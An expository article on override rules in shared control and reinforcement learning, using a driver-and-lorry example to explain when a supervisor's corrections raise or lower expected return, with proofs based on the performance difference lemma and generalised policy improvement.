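# Overrides in shared control: when a supervisor's corrections preserve performance and when they lower it

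## What is an override rule, and what is it judged against?

Shared control, or shared autonomy, is the control of one machine by two parties at once, usually a person and a computer. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces the idea to Ray Goertz's remotely operated manipulator arm of 1949, and *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) lists later uses in robot arms, drones and surgery. Both parties can also be programs. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a fixed "teacher" program guards a "student" program that is still learning its task.

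An override rule determines whose action the machine carries out. Suppose a driver is behind a slow lorry on a road with an overtaking lane, in a car whose software can take over the steering. She can follow the lorry or pull out, and once she has pulled out, she can complete the pass or drop back. The car usually goes where she steers it, but at some moments the software replaces her steering with its own. The driver's way of acting is the base policy, the one that acts by default, and the software is the supervisor. An override replaces the base policy's action with the supervisor's at one step. Papers also use other names for the pair, such as pilot and copilot, student and teacher, or human and assistant.

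### States, values and advantages

A state is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next. The example has two states, "behind the lorry" and "in the overtaking lane". A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. When the driver is behind the lorry, she pulls out half the time. Once in the overtaking lane, she loses her nerve and drops back three times out of four. The software never begins an overtake, but it always completes one that the driver has begun.

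In this example, following the lorry to the end of the road earns 6 points and completing a pass earns 10. Dropping back earns 2, because the driver has lost time and is still behind the lorry. Pulling out earns nothing by itself.

| State | Action | Driver's probability | Action value, driver continues | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry | Follow | 1/2 | 6 | +1 |
| Behind the lorry | Pull out | 1/2 | 4 | −1 |
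| Overtaking lane | Complete the pass | 1/4 | 10 | +6 |
| Overtaking lane | Drop back | 3/4 | 2 | −2 |

The state value V(s) is the average total reward from state s onwards under a named policy. In the overtaking lane the driver's is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4. Behind the lorry it is ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. Every trip starts behind the lorry, so 5 is also her expected return, written J. The software on its own would follow the lorry every time, for an expected return of 6. (Many papers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with the discount factor γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Here γ is 1.)

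The action value Q(s,a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and using the named policy from then on. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the driver, following the lorry has an advantage of 6 − 5 = +1.

An action value always assumes a continuation, meaning the policy that acts after the present step. Pulling out is worth 4 only because the driver will probably drop back afterwards. If the software took over for the rest of the road, the same turn of the wheel would be worth 10. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in chess. An engine rates a move on the assumption of perfect play afterwards, so a human who cannot find the follow-up moves may do worse with the engine's top choice than with a lower-rated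 move. What an override rule can guarantee depends on which continuation it assumes.

### The mixed policy and its gate

Let φ(s) be the override probability, the probability that the supervisor's action is the one carried out in state s. Narayanan and colleagues call φ a gating function. The behaviour that results is the mixed policy:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\varphi(s))\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \varphi(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s)$$

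With φ = 0.4 behind the lorry, the driver's choice takes effect 60% of the time, and she pulls out in half of those cases. So the car pulls out on 30% of trips and stays behind the lorry on the other 70%. Xue and colleagues use the same formula but restrict the gate to 0 or 1, so one party has full control in any given state.

The gate in this formula depends on the state alone. It fires equally often whether the driver is about to complete the pass or about to drop back. Other gates also take the base policy's proposed action as an input. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, build one for safety: the learning program proposes an action, the gate compares it with a set of flagged state-action pairs, and a proposal inside the set gives way to an action from a backup policy, which engineers trust to keep the system safe. In symbols,

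$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ not flagged}] + w(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s),$$

where w(s) is the probability that the base policy proposes a flagged action.

The difference matters even when both gates fire equally often. Suppose each overrides on three quarters of the visits to the overtaking lane. The state-only gate brings the value there to ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5, while a gate that flags only dropping back brings it to 10. Some of the state-only gate's overrides change nothing because the driver would have completed the pass anyway. So the override rate, the share of all steps that are overridden, does not by itself determine the result. In an intermediate design, one of the gates of Xue and colleagues averages over everything the student might do in the present state, so it needs the student's policy but not the particular proposal.

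### Switching is not averaging

An override replaces one whole action with another. Much of robotics instead takes a weighted average of the two commands, such as (1−α) times the operator's plus α times the machine's. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) counts this linear blending among the most widely used methods. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes switching between the two commands as an extreme case of blending, with a step function that gives all control to one party or the other. It also warns that a blended action may be worse than following either policy.

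Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of the road. The driver steers 15 degrees left and the software 15 degrees right. Either would clear the tree, but an equal blend is zero degrees, which hits it. The safe directions form two separate ranges with a gap between them (a "nonconvex" set), and the average of a point from each can land in the gap. The BarrierIK paper gives this as the reason linear blending fails in cluttered scenes. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes a related objection, that linear blending limits the machine to a single optimal decision and then averages it with whatever the operator does. A planner that kept both routes as options could have helped the driver go left. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) treats such an obstacle as a "decision point",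 where the machine's distribution over directions has two peaks. The training reward favours the operator's command at these points.

The mixed-policy formula also takes an average, but of probabilities rather than commands. With φ = ½, the car goes left on half the occasions and right on the other half, and never straight on. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) uses the same method for commands such as "up" and "right", which have no single command between them. But if the software made a new random choice every tenth of a second, the car would jerk left and right and might still hit the tree. Switching ensures that one of the two parties chose each action, but not that the actions together follow either party's plan.

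### The tolerance rule

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposed a rule between overriding the user and leaving the user alone. Oh and colleagues (2021) called it the earliest "model-free" method for shared control, meaning that it learns from trial and reward without a model of the machine's dynamics. The copilot estimates the value of every available action and subtracts the value of the worst one. An action is feasible if this difference is at least (1−α) times the difference for the best action. The copilot then takes the feasible action most similar to the user's.

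Suppose the best action has a value of 10, the worst 2 and the user's 6. The best action then exceeds the worst by 8, and the user's exceeds it by 4. With the tolerance α at 0.6, an action must exceed the worst by at least 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the user's action stands. With α at 0.4, the threshold rises to 4.8, and the copilot substitutes the feasible action nearest to the user's, which need not be the best one. At α = 0 only a best action passes, and at α = 1 every action does. The rule subtracts the worst action's value because action values can all be negative, in which case requiring a plain percentage of the best value could leave no action feasible.

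The rule stays near the user's command because people steer by watching what their own commands do, and their commands get worse when a copilot keeps ignoring them. However, Reddy and colleagues learn the values by Q-learning, whose estimates assume that the best-rated action is taken at every later step. The rule continues to let the user's lower-rated actions through, so the values are estimated for a sequence of actions that the rule does not produce.

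### Four yardsticks

In the lorry example, with φ = 0.4 behind the lorry and no overrides in the overtaking lane, the expected return is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. That is better than the driver alone (5) but worse than the software alone (6). If the gate instead leaves the driver free behind the lorry and always gives the software control in the overtaking lane, half the trips have a return of 6 and half have a return of 10. The average is 8, which is higher than either the driver or the software achieves alone. The best possible policy always pulls out and completes the pass, for a return of 10.

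A guarantee about an override rule can therefore be relative to the base policy alone, the supervisor alone, the better of the two, or the best possible policy, and a claim such as "the override never hurts" means little unless the comparison is specified. Narayanan and colleagues measure an override's benefit against the base policy, as the action's value minus the state's value, both with the human continuing. Xue and colleagues prove a bound against the supervisor. The mixed policy's return is at least the supervisor's, less an amount that grows with the margin by which the supervisor's action must be rated higher before it overrides. The bound's usefulness depends on how well the supervisor performs. If the supervisor's return is 2 and a driver's unaided return is 5, overrides could lower the driver's return to 2 without violating the bound.

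Reddy and colleagues hoped that a pilot and copilot sharing control would outperform the better of the two working alone, which they tested by experiment but did not prove. One of their simulated pilots played the Lunar Lander video game well except that it tended to repeat its previous action. Alone, this pilot landed successfully in 15% of episodes and the copilot in 2.6%, while together they succeeded in 28.7%. However, the team crashed slightly more often than the copilot alone, 18.6% against 15.6%, so whether sharing control helped depends on the outcome measured as well as the baseline used for comparison.

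Wagener and colleagues go for the most demanding comparison. They bound how far their learned policy, running without overrides after training, can fall short of any comparator policy, the best one included. The bound loosens as the comparator itself becomes more likely to trigger the gate. (For safety, as opposed to return, their yardstick is the backup policy.)

### The performance difference lemma

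Most of these guarantees rest on one identity, and the usual citation for it is Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) more carefully calls their paper "one of the first references". The lemma holds for any two policies π′ and π with the same starting states:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

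In words, how much better π′ is than π equals the sum, over every state π′ visits, of the advantage of its action as measured under π. Kakade and Langford write the right-hand side as an average over states multiplied by 1/(1−γ), which is equivalent. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) gives the version without discounting, which is the one that applies to the lorry.

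Let π be the driver and π′ the best possible policy, which pulls out and completes the pass. In the table, the driver's advantages for those two actions are −1 and +6. They sum to 5, which equals the gap in return between the two policies, 10 − 5 = 5.

The sum comes out right because the intermediate values cancel. An advantage is, on average, the reward now plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Pulling out gives 0 + 4 − 5, and completing the pass gives 10 + 0 − 4. The two 4s cancel, which leaves the total reward, 10, minus the driver's value at the start, 5. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted version by the same cancellation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the proof as changing one policy into the other bit by bit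 and tracking the difference in reward.

The weights must come from visits made with the overrides in place. The driver alone reaches the overtaking lane on only half her trips, so weighting by her visits would give −1 + ½ × 6 = 2, which is wrong by 3. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". This is a problem in practice because data from the driver's unassisted trips show where she goes, and overrides will take the car elsewhere.

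For a mixed policy whose gate depends on the state alone, the lemma gets simpler. The base policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state (behind the lorry, ½ × 1 − ½ × 1), so the steps it keeps add nothing to the sum, and only the supervisor's share remains:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \varphi(s_t)\, A^{\text{base}}(s_t, \text{sup})\Big]$$

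Here A^base(s, sup) is the average advantage, under the base policy, of the action the supervisor would take in s. Kakade and Langford take the same step for a mixture with the same probability in every state. With the gate that overrides only in the overtaking lane, the car reaches that lane on half the trips, and the software's action there has an advantage of 6. The gain is 0.5 × 6 = 3, and 5 + 3 = 8, which matches the result found above by counting trips.

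## When does an override never lower expected return?

The mixed policy does at least as well as the base policy if the supervisor overrides only where the base policy's advantage for the supervisor's action is zero or more. The gain from overrides is a sum whose terms combine probabilities, discount factors and this advantage. Only the advantage can be negative, so under this condition no term is negative.

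This is a form of the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about sequential decisions. It holds even if the supervisor overrides repeatedly, although the advantage is calculated from action values that assume the base policy acts at every later step. A proof that adds the overrides one step at a time shows why.

### Comparing actions by the base policy's values

Let V₀(s) be the driver's own state value, with no overrides at all. Now let the override rule run for one step and then switch it off, so that the driver finishes the trip unaided. The value becomes

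$$V_1(s) = (1-\varphi(s))\,V_0(s) + \varphi(s)\,Q^{\text{base}}(s,\text{sup}) \;\ge\; V_0(s),$$

where Q^base(s, sup) is the average action value, with the driver continuing, of what the supervisor would do in s. The inequality follows from the rule itself, since φ(s) is above zero only where Q^base(s, sup) is at least V₀(s).

Next let the rule run for two steps. The first step has the same probabilities and rewards as before, but it now leads to states worth V₁ instead of V₀. V₁ is at least V₀ in every state, so V₂ is at least V₁. By the same argument V₃ is at least V₂, and so on. Running the rule for the whole trip is the limit of this sequence, so its value is at least V₀ as well. (The limit exists if the trip ends after a fixed number of steps or if γ is below 1.)

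If the software in the lorry example overrides only in the overtaking lane, V₀ and V₁ are both 5 behind the lorry, because the rule changes nothing on the first step. V₂ is already the full 8.

The result holds from every state, not just on average over trips. Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) proves the lemma from a single starting state by a similar unrolling. The gap in expected return between two policies at that state equals the average advantage of the first action plus γ times the gap at the next state. If no advantage along the way is negative, the gap is not negative either.

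Some action always qualifies, because V₀(s) is an average of the base policy's action values and the highest of them cannot be below that average. Narayanan and colleagues choose this highest-valued action, using the human's own values.

A gate that sees the proposed action can instead override only when the supervisor's action has a higher value than the proposal, with the base policy continuing in both cases. Suppose the software could offer the driver only one alternative in the overtaking lane, worth 3 by her values. Her own average there is 4. If the software always imposed the alternative, the value of the state would fall to 3. If it stepped in only when she was about to drop back, which is worth 2, the value would rise to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 3 = 4.75. The same proof covers this gate because each replacement raises the value of the action the car carries out.

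The rule guarantees an expected return no lower than the base policy's, but it doesn't guarantee that every extra override helps. Behind the lorry, following has an advantage of +1 for the driver, so the rule allows the software to make her follow every time. If it does, the car never reaches the overtaking lane and the expected return is 6. That is higher than the 5 she gets unaided, but 2 points lower than with the override in the overtaking lane alone. The rule allows the extra override because her values are calculated without the help she would get in the overtaking lane.

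Narayanan and colleagues face this problem when they allow several overrides in one chess game. Ideally they would use the mixed policy's values, but these depend on the override rule that the values are supposed to determine. They use the human's values instead and call the result a heuristic, since it may not make the best use of the overrides. By the policy improvement theorem, any number of overrides chosen this way still leaves the expected result at least as good as the human's own, provided that the human's values are exact and the human plays the same way whether or not the engine has stepped in.

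### Comparing actions by the supervisor's values

The base policy's values can be hard to get. Narayanan and colleagues trained their model of human play on 256 million chess positions. A fixed supervisor program can learn its own values more easily. In Xue and colleagues' driving experiments, the teacher first drove alone for 50,000 steps while a set of networks learned to predict its returns. Its actions included some random noise so that it would encounter more of the road.

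The rule then computes how expected return would change if the base policy acted now and the supervisor acted from the next step on. This change, A^sup(s, base), is the average action value of the base policy's choices in state s, with the supervisor acting afterwards, minus the supervisor's state value V^sup(s). The rule flags a state when A^sup(s, base) is negative, and the supervisor acts in every flagged state.

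The performance difference lemma again gives the proof, with the supervisor as the reference this time. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on imitation learning that credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 as well as to Kakade and Langford, writes it in a convenient form, with the visits of one policy and the action values of the other. Taking the mixed policy's visits and the supervisor's values, and adding a discount factor, gives

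$$J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \big(\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s_t)\big)\,Q^{\text{sup}}(s_t,a)\Big].$$

The mixed policy is (1−φ) parts base policy and φ parts supervisor, so the difference in the inner brackets is (1−φ) times the difference between supervisor and base policy. Reversing the sign leaves

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(1-\varphi(s_t))\,A^{\text{sup}}(s_t,\text{base})\Big].$$

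In a flagged state, φ is 1 and the term is zero, because the supervisor acts as it would have anyway. In any other state, A^sup(s, base) is zero or more. The sum therefore cannot be negative, so the mixed policy does at least as well as the supervisor.

This rule works well in the lorry example. By the software's values, pulling out is worth 10 and following is worth 6. Behind the lorry, the driver's choices therefore average 8, compared with 6 for the software's, so the software doesn't intervene. In the overtaking lane, her choices average 4, compared with 10 for the software's, so it takes over. The expected return is 8, the software's 6 plus the 2 points that the driver's choices add behind the lorry.

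The two proofs put the risk in opposite places. Measured against the base policy, only an override can lower the return, and doing nothing is free. Measured against the supervisor, only the steps without an override can lower it, and a needless override costs nothing. This is why the supervisor has to replace every flagged action: each one that slips through adds a negative term. (What happens when overrides take place only some of the time needs separate treatment.)

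### The cost of a margin

A supervisor that steps in at the slightest predicted loss may interrupt constantly. Xue and colleagues therefore add a margin ε and override only when

$$V^{\text{sup}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\,Q^{\text{sup}}(s,a) > \varepsilon.$$

Their Theorem 3.4 bounds what this tolerance can cost:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

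where β is an override rate. The bound follows from the formula above in three steps. Steps with an override still contribute nothing. Each step without one now contributes at least −ε, since a larger loss would have triggered the gate. It remains to add up the discount weights of the steps without an override. The weights of all steps together come to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). If b is the share of that total which falls on steps with an override, the rest is (1−b)/(1−γ), so the loss is at most (1−b)ε/(1−γ).

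The loss is zero when ε = 0, as before, and also when b = 1, because the supervisor is then in control at every step. The worst case is b = 0 with a base policy that loses just under the margin on every step and so never triggers an override.

The permitted loss is large in realistic settings. Their driving experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 1.2, with thresholds chosen to keep overrides below 5% of steps. At 5%, the bound allows a loss of 0.95 × 1.2 / 0.01 = 114 points against the teacher, in a task where reaching the destination earns 20. The loss can grow this large because a small margin at each step adds up over many steps. Their program also has a second trigger, which hands control to the teacher when the value networks disagree. This cannot weaken the bound, by the argument about needless overrides.

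The theorem puts no upper limit on how much a base policy can raise the return by taking better actions than the supervisor usually would, as the driver does by pulling out.

### Which override rate belongs in the bound?

The derivation produces b, the plain (discounted) share of steps with an override. Xue and colleagues define β differently, as an override rate weighted by how much the two policies disagree:

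$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\big[\varphi(s)\,\lVert \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\,\lVert \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1}.$$

Here d_mix weights each state by how often the mixed policy visits it, with later visits discounted as usual. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. This sum is 0 when the policies are identical and 2 when they have no action in common.

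The two rates can differ widely, and the theorem is false if the weighted rate is used. Suppose each step on a road is equally likely to be a bend or a straight, regardless of anyone's actions. On bends the driver always steers differently from the software and loses 3 points. On straights she steers as the software would nine times in ten, and the tenth time she makes a mistake that loses 10 points, for an average loss of 1. With a margin of 1, the software overrides on every bend and on no straight, so b is ½. With γ = 0.9, the discount weights sum to 10 and half of that total falls on straights, so the mixed policy loses 5 points against the software alone, which is exactly the loss the bound with b allows.

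The disagreement is 2 on bends and 0.2 on straights, so β = 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The theorem as printed then bounds the loss at 0.91 points, but the true loss is 5. The printed bound is too tight whenever the two policies disagree more on the steps with overrides than on the rest, which is probably the usual case.

The error comes from the order of two steps in the appendix. The proof first takes (1−β) outside the sum, then replaces the remaining advantage by −ε in every state. But overrides occur in the states where the advantage is below −ε, so the replacement is not valid there. Applying the margin first, and only on steps without an override, gives the correct sum, with a factor of 1−b. The appendix also restates the theorem without any such factor, as a loss of at most ε/(1−γ). That version holds because b cannot be negative. It has the same dependence on γ, so the paper's main comparison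 between gates still holds.

### Overriding on mere disagreement

A supervisor can also override whenever the base policy acts differently than the supervisor would, without estimating any values. In the action-based gate of Xue and colleagues, the teacher takes over when the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's actions falls below a threshold. The mixed policy's return then stays within a bound above and below the teacher's, but the bound grows with 1/(1−γ)² instead of 1/(1−γ).

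Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, write out the full derivation for software that changes lanes on a motorway. They start from the same lemma. The supervisor's own actions have an average advantage of zero under its own values, so the mixed policy can gain or lose only to the extent that its action probabilities differ from the supervisor's. In any state, the gain or loss is at most the disagreement times the largest possible advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no advantage can exceed R_max/(1−γ), the most that anyone could earn over the whole future. Adding up the steps contributes another 1/(1−γ):

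$$|J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}})| \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\lVert \pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot\mid s) - \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1.$$

The mixed policy disagrees with the supervisor only on steps without an override, so its average disagreement is exactly (1−β) times that of the base policy, where β is the weighted override rate. This holds whatever triggers the override. Huang and colleagues' gate, for example, responds to a safety cost on the previous step, and once it fires, the teacher drives until the end of the episode.

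One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps on which the policies can differ, and the other is the most return a single difference can lose, which could be all the return from then on. The loss can in fact grow nearly as the square of 1/(1−γ). Suppose the software earns 1 point per step for staying on the road. The driver steers exactly as the software would, except that on one step in ten thousand she puts the car in a ditch, where it earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.99, the software's expected return is 100 and hers is about 99. With γ = 0.999, the software's is 1,000 and hers is about 909. The effective length of the trip has grown tenfold and her loss about ninetyfold.

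A gate based only on disagreement would hardly react to this driver, who agrees with the software 99.99% of the time. With γ = 0.999, letting her steer for one step lowers the return on average by a ten-thousandth of 1,000 points, or 0.1, so a value-based gate with a margin of 0.05 would let the software take over. The value-based rule removes the second factor of 1/(1−γ) because it already accounts for how much a deviation lowers the return.

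This improvement holds only if the margin ε, which is in units of return, stays fixed as trips get longer. If ε grew in proportion to the largest possible return, the bound on lost return would again grow with the square of trip length. A fixed margin needs value estimates that stay accurate over long trips, while the disagreement gate needs only action probabilities. Xue and colleagues list the need for rewards as a limitation of their method.

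The bound from disagreement is also very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between 0 and 100, and the bound is 10,000 times the average disagreement. The bound is informative only if that average is below 0.01, meaning the mixed policy and the supervisor choose differently on fewer than one step in two hundred.

Huang and colleagues remove the student's disagreement from the bound by assuming that the student gives every action a probability of at least δ, then replacing the disagreement with √(−2 log δ). Disagreement is at most 2 by definition, so this helps only if δ is above about 0.135. Their car has five actions, so a student with δ that high could never choose any one action more than 46% of the time and would drive rather erratically. They claim only that the return stays near the teacher's, not that it improves steadily.

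Xue and colleagues use the gate's threshold instead. Their proof applies the threshold in every state, although it limits the disagreement only in states where the gate has not fired. The plain share is therefore again the right factor once the formula no longer contains the disagreement.

They also argue that the upper half of the bound limits the mixed policy's performance when the teacher is mediocre, but the bound is too loose to do so in practice. The gate can limit performance, as their example of a teacher that prefers to stay behind a slow vehicle shows. If the software in the lorry example overrode every departure from its own behaviour, the driver would never pull out, and the return would be 6 instead of 8.

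The same inequality, with β in place of 1−β, limits how far the mixed policy's return can differ from the base policy's. The two returns stay closer when overrides are rarer and when the supervisor and the base policy disagree less where overrides happen. The inequality limits both gains and losses, so it does not rule out a loss.

### The short road

None of the results based on the supervisor's values guarantees that an override won't lower the base policy's expected return. Suppose a driver reaches a fork. The base policy can manage the short road and gets a return of 10 there, while the supervisor can't manage it and would get 0. Either would get 6 on the long road. Rewards are not discounted, and the choice at the fork is the only decision that matters.

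| | Short road | Long road | Choice when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy continues | 10 | 6 | Short road, for 10 |
| Supervisor continues | 0 | 6 | Long road, for 6 |

The base policy chooses the short road. The supervisor's action value for that choice is 0, because it is calculated as if the supervisor will be driving. The supervisor's state value at the fork is 6. The rule flags the choice, the supervisor replaces it, and the car takes the long road for a return of 6.

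The override lowers the return from the base policy's 10 to 6, which is also what the supervisor earns alone. Both of the supervisor's value estimates are exactly right for a trip on which it drives, but it would not have been driving on the short road.

Using the base policy's values would have prevented the override. If the base policy continues afterward, the long road has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, and the rule from the policy improvement theorem allows only overrides with an advantage of zero or more. A margin of at least 6 would also have prevented it. But for this single decision, the guarantee relative to the supervisor would then be a return of at least 6 − 6 = 0, which any driver could achieve by not moving.

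In the reverse case, the supervisor would earn 10 on the short road and the base policy would earn 0 there, so the base policy takes the long road for 6. If the rule uses the base policy's values, sending the car down the short road is worth 0, so the supervisor does not override. The return is 6, the same as the base policy's but 4 less than the supervisor would earn alone.

In this case, a rule based on optimal values does worse than either party would alone. The optimal value of the short road is 10, because the best possible driver would earn 10 on it. If the supervisor overrides at the fork on that basis and then hands back control, the base policy cannot drive that road, and the return is 0. The base policy alone would have earned 6, and the supervisor alone 10.

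The handover causes the loss. If the supervisor kept monitoring the car on the short road and replaced every flagged action there, the car would earn the full 10. The supervisor in this version is optimal, so its values equal the optimal values, and the guarantee relative to the supervisor applies.

A chess engine that suggests one move and then leaves the human to play on is like a supervisor that overrides once and hands back control. Narayanan and colleagues simulated such single overrides with a model of human play. When the simulated player was weak (rated 800), choosing the move by its value under human play did over 2% better than choosing it by the engine's values. The advantage was only about 0.3% for a strong player (rated 2400), whose later moves would be closer to those the engine's values assume.

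### Which values protect which party?

The table assumes that any values a rule uses are exact and that the base policy does not change its behaviour in response to overrides. It is harder to say whether one rule can protect both parties at once.

| Values used to compare actions | Yardstick protected | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's own | Base policy | Each override has an advantage of zero or more with the base policy continuing |
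| Supervisor's own, no margin | Supervisor | The supervisor replaces every flagged action |
| Supervisor's own, margin ε | Supervisor, less (1−b)ε/(1−γ) | The supervisor replaces every action whose predicted loss exceeds ε; b is the plain discounted share of steps with an override |
| None; override on disagreement | Supervisor, less an amount that grows with 1/(1−γ)² | The base policy stays close to the supervisor on the steps without an override |
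| Optimal values, base policy continues | Neither | No condition on the override alone is enough; the base policy would have to continue optimally |
| Optimal values, supervisor plays optimally and keeps control where needed | Supervisor, and so also the base policy | The supervisor replaces every flagged action to the end |

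## Can one rule do at least as well as both parties alone?

Yes, a rule can do this if it uses exact state values for both the base policy and the supervisor. In each state, it gives control to the party whose own state value is higher. From every state, the mixed policy then does at least as well as whichever party would do better from there alone.

At the fork in the short-road example, the base policy's value is 10 and the supervisor's is 6. The base policy stays in charge, takes the short road and earns 10. In the reverse case, only the supervisor can manage the short road, so its value at the fork is 10 and the base policy's is 6. The supervisor takes over and keeps control on the short road, where the base policy's value is 0, so the return is again 10.

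The rule from the policy improvement theorem forbids this second override, because its advantage is 0 − 6 = −6 if the base policy resumes control right after it. It does no harm here because the base policy does not resume control right away. Control returns to the base policy only in a state where that policy would earn at least as much as the supervisor.

### The proof

Let M(s) be the larger of the two state values in s, and let i be the party that the rule puts in control there. Party i's value is the reward for its next action plus its own discounted value in the next state s′. M is at least as large as party i's value in every state, so

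$$M(s) = V^{i}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^{i}(s')\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma M(s')\big].$$

The same inequality holds at s′ and at every later state. Substituting each inequality into the one before it replaces the right-hand side, step by step, with the rewards that the mixed policy collects. The remaining M term becomes zero when the trip ends, or discounting shrinks it toward zero. So M(s) is at most the mixed policy's value in s.

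Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, prove this for any number of policies. They use a version of the performance difference lemma in which the reference can be any function of the state. They need this generality because M is usually not the value of any single policy.

The guarantee is also stronger than matching whichever party does better on average. Suppose half of all trips start in town, where the driver alone scores 10 and the software alone scores 4, and half start on the motorway, where the figures are reversed. Each party alone averages 7, but the rule guarantees an average of at least 10 because it can choose a different party for each start.

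Any further gain comes from handovers. The inequality above is strict only if the other party may have the higher value in the next state. Adding up the differences gives

$$V^{\text{mix}}(s_0) - M(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\big(M(s_{t+1}) - V^{i_t}(s_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

where i_t is the party in control at step t. Each handover adds the amount by which the new party's value exceeds the old party's.

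These gains can be very large. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) calls the rule "max-following" and gives an example that amounts to a corridor with three positions, where each move to a neighbouring position earns 1 point. One policy always goes right and the other always goes left, so each earns at most 2 points before it gets stuck at an end. The mixed policy goes back and forth. In 100 steps from the left end, it earns the 2 points that the first policy would have earned plus 2 more for each of 49 handovers, for a total of 100.

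### Rating actions instead of parties

In the lorry example, the rule does no better than the software alone. The software's value is higher than the driver's both behind the lorry (6 against 5) and in the overtaking lane (10 against 4), so the software drives the whole way and follows the lorry, for a return of 6. The gate that compared actions by the software's values earned 8, because it let the driver pull out. Cheng and colleagues call this a degenerate case, in which one party is better in every state and the mixed policy is the same as that party's policy.

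Comparing actions avoids the problem. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, rate each action by the highest action value it has under any of the available policies, and take the action with the highest rating:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{i}(s,a).$$

This is called generalised policy improvement. Behind the lorry, pulling out is worth 4 if the driver continues and 10 if the software does, so its rating is the higher value, 10. Following is worth 6 either way. Under the rule, the car therefore pulls out and completes the pass, earning 10, the best possible return.

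The proof is nearly the same. Each action is rated on the assumption that some policy i acts from the next step on. In the next state, the rule's choice is rated at least as high as any action policy i would take, so letting the rule choose for one more step before policy i takes over cannot lower the value. Repeating this argument at every later step completes the proof.

The theorem also covers estimated values. If every estimate is within ε of the true action value, for every policy, state and action, then

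$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At any one step, the rule may prefer an action rated ε too high to one rated ε too low, and so lose up to 2ε. The discount weights over all steps sum to 1/(1−γ), so the total loss can reach 2ε/(1−γ), which is 20 points when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Barreto and colleagues note that this limit is the same with only one policy to improve on, so comparing more policies does not raise it as long as all the estimates are equally accurate.

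Generalised policy improvement can choose an action that neither party proposed, which an override rule cannot do. But a gate with access to both proposals can use the same ratings and carry out the higher-rated one, and the guarantee still holds. The ratings of the base policy's proposals average at least V^base(s), and those of the supervisor's proposals average at least V^sup(s). The higher of the two ratings therefore averages at least M(s), and the rest of the first proof applies.

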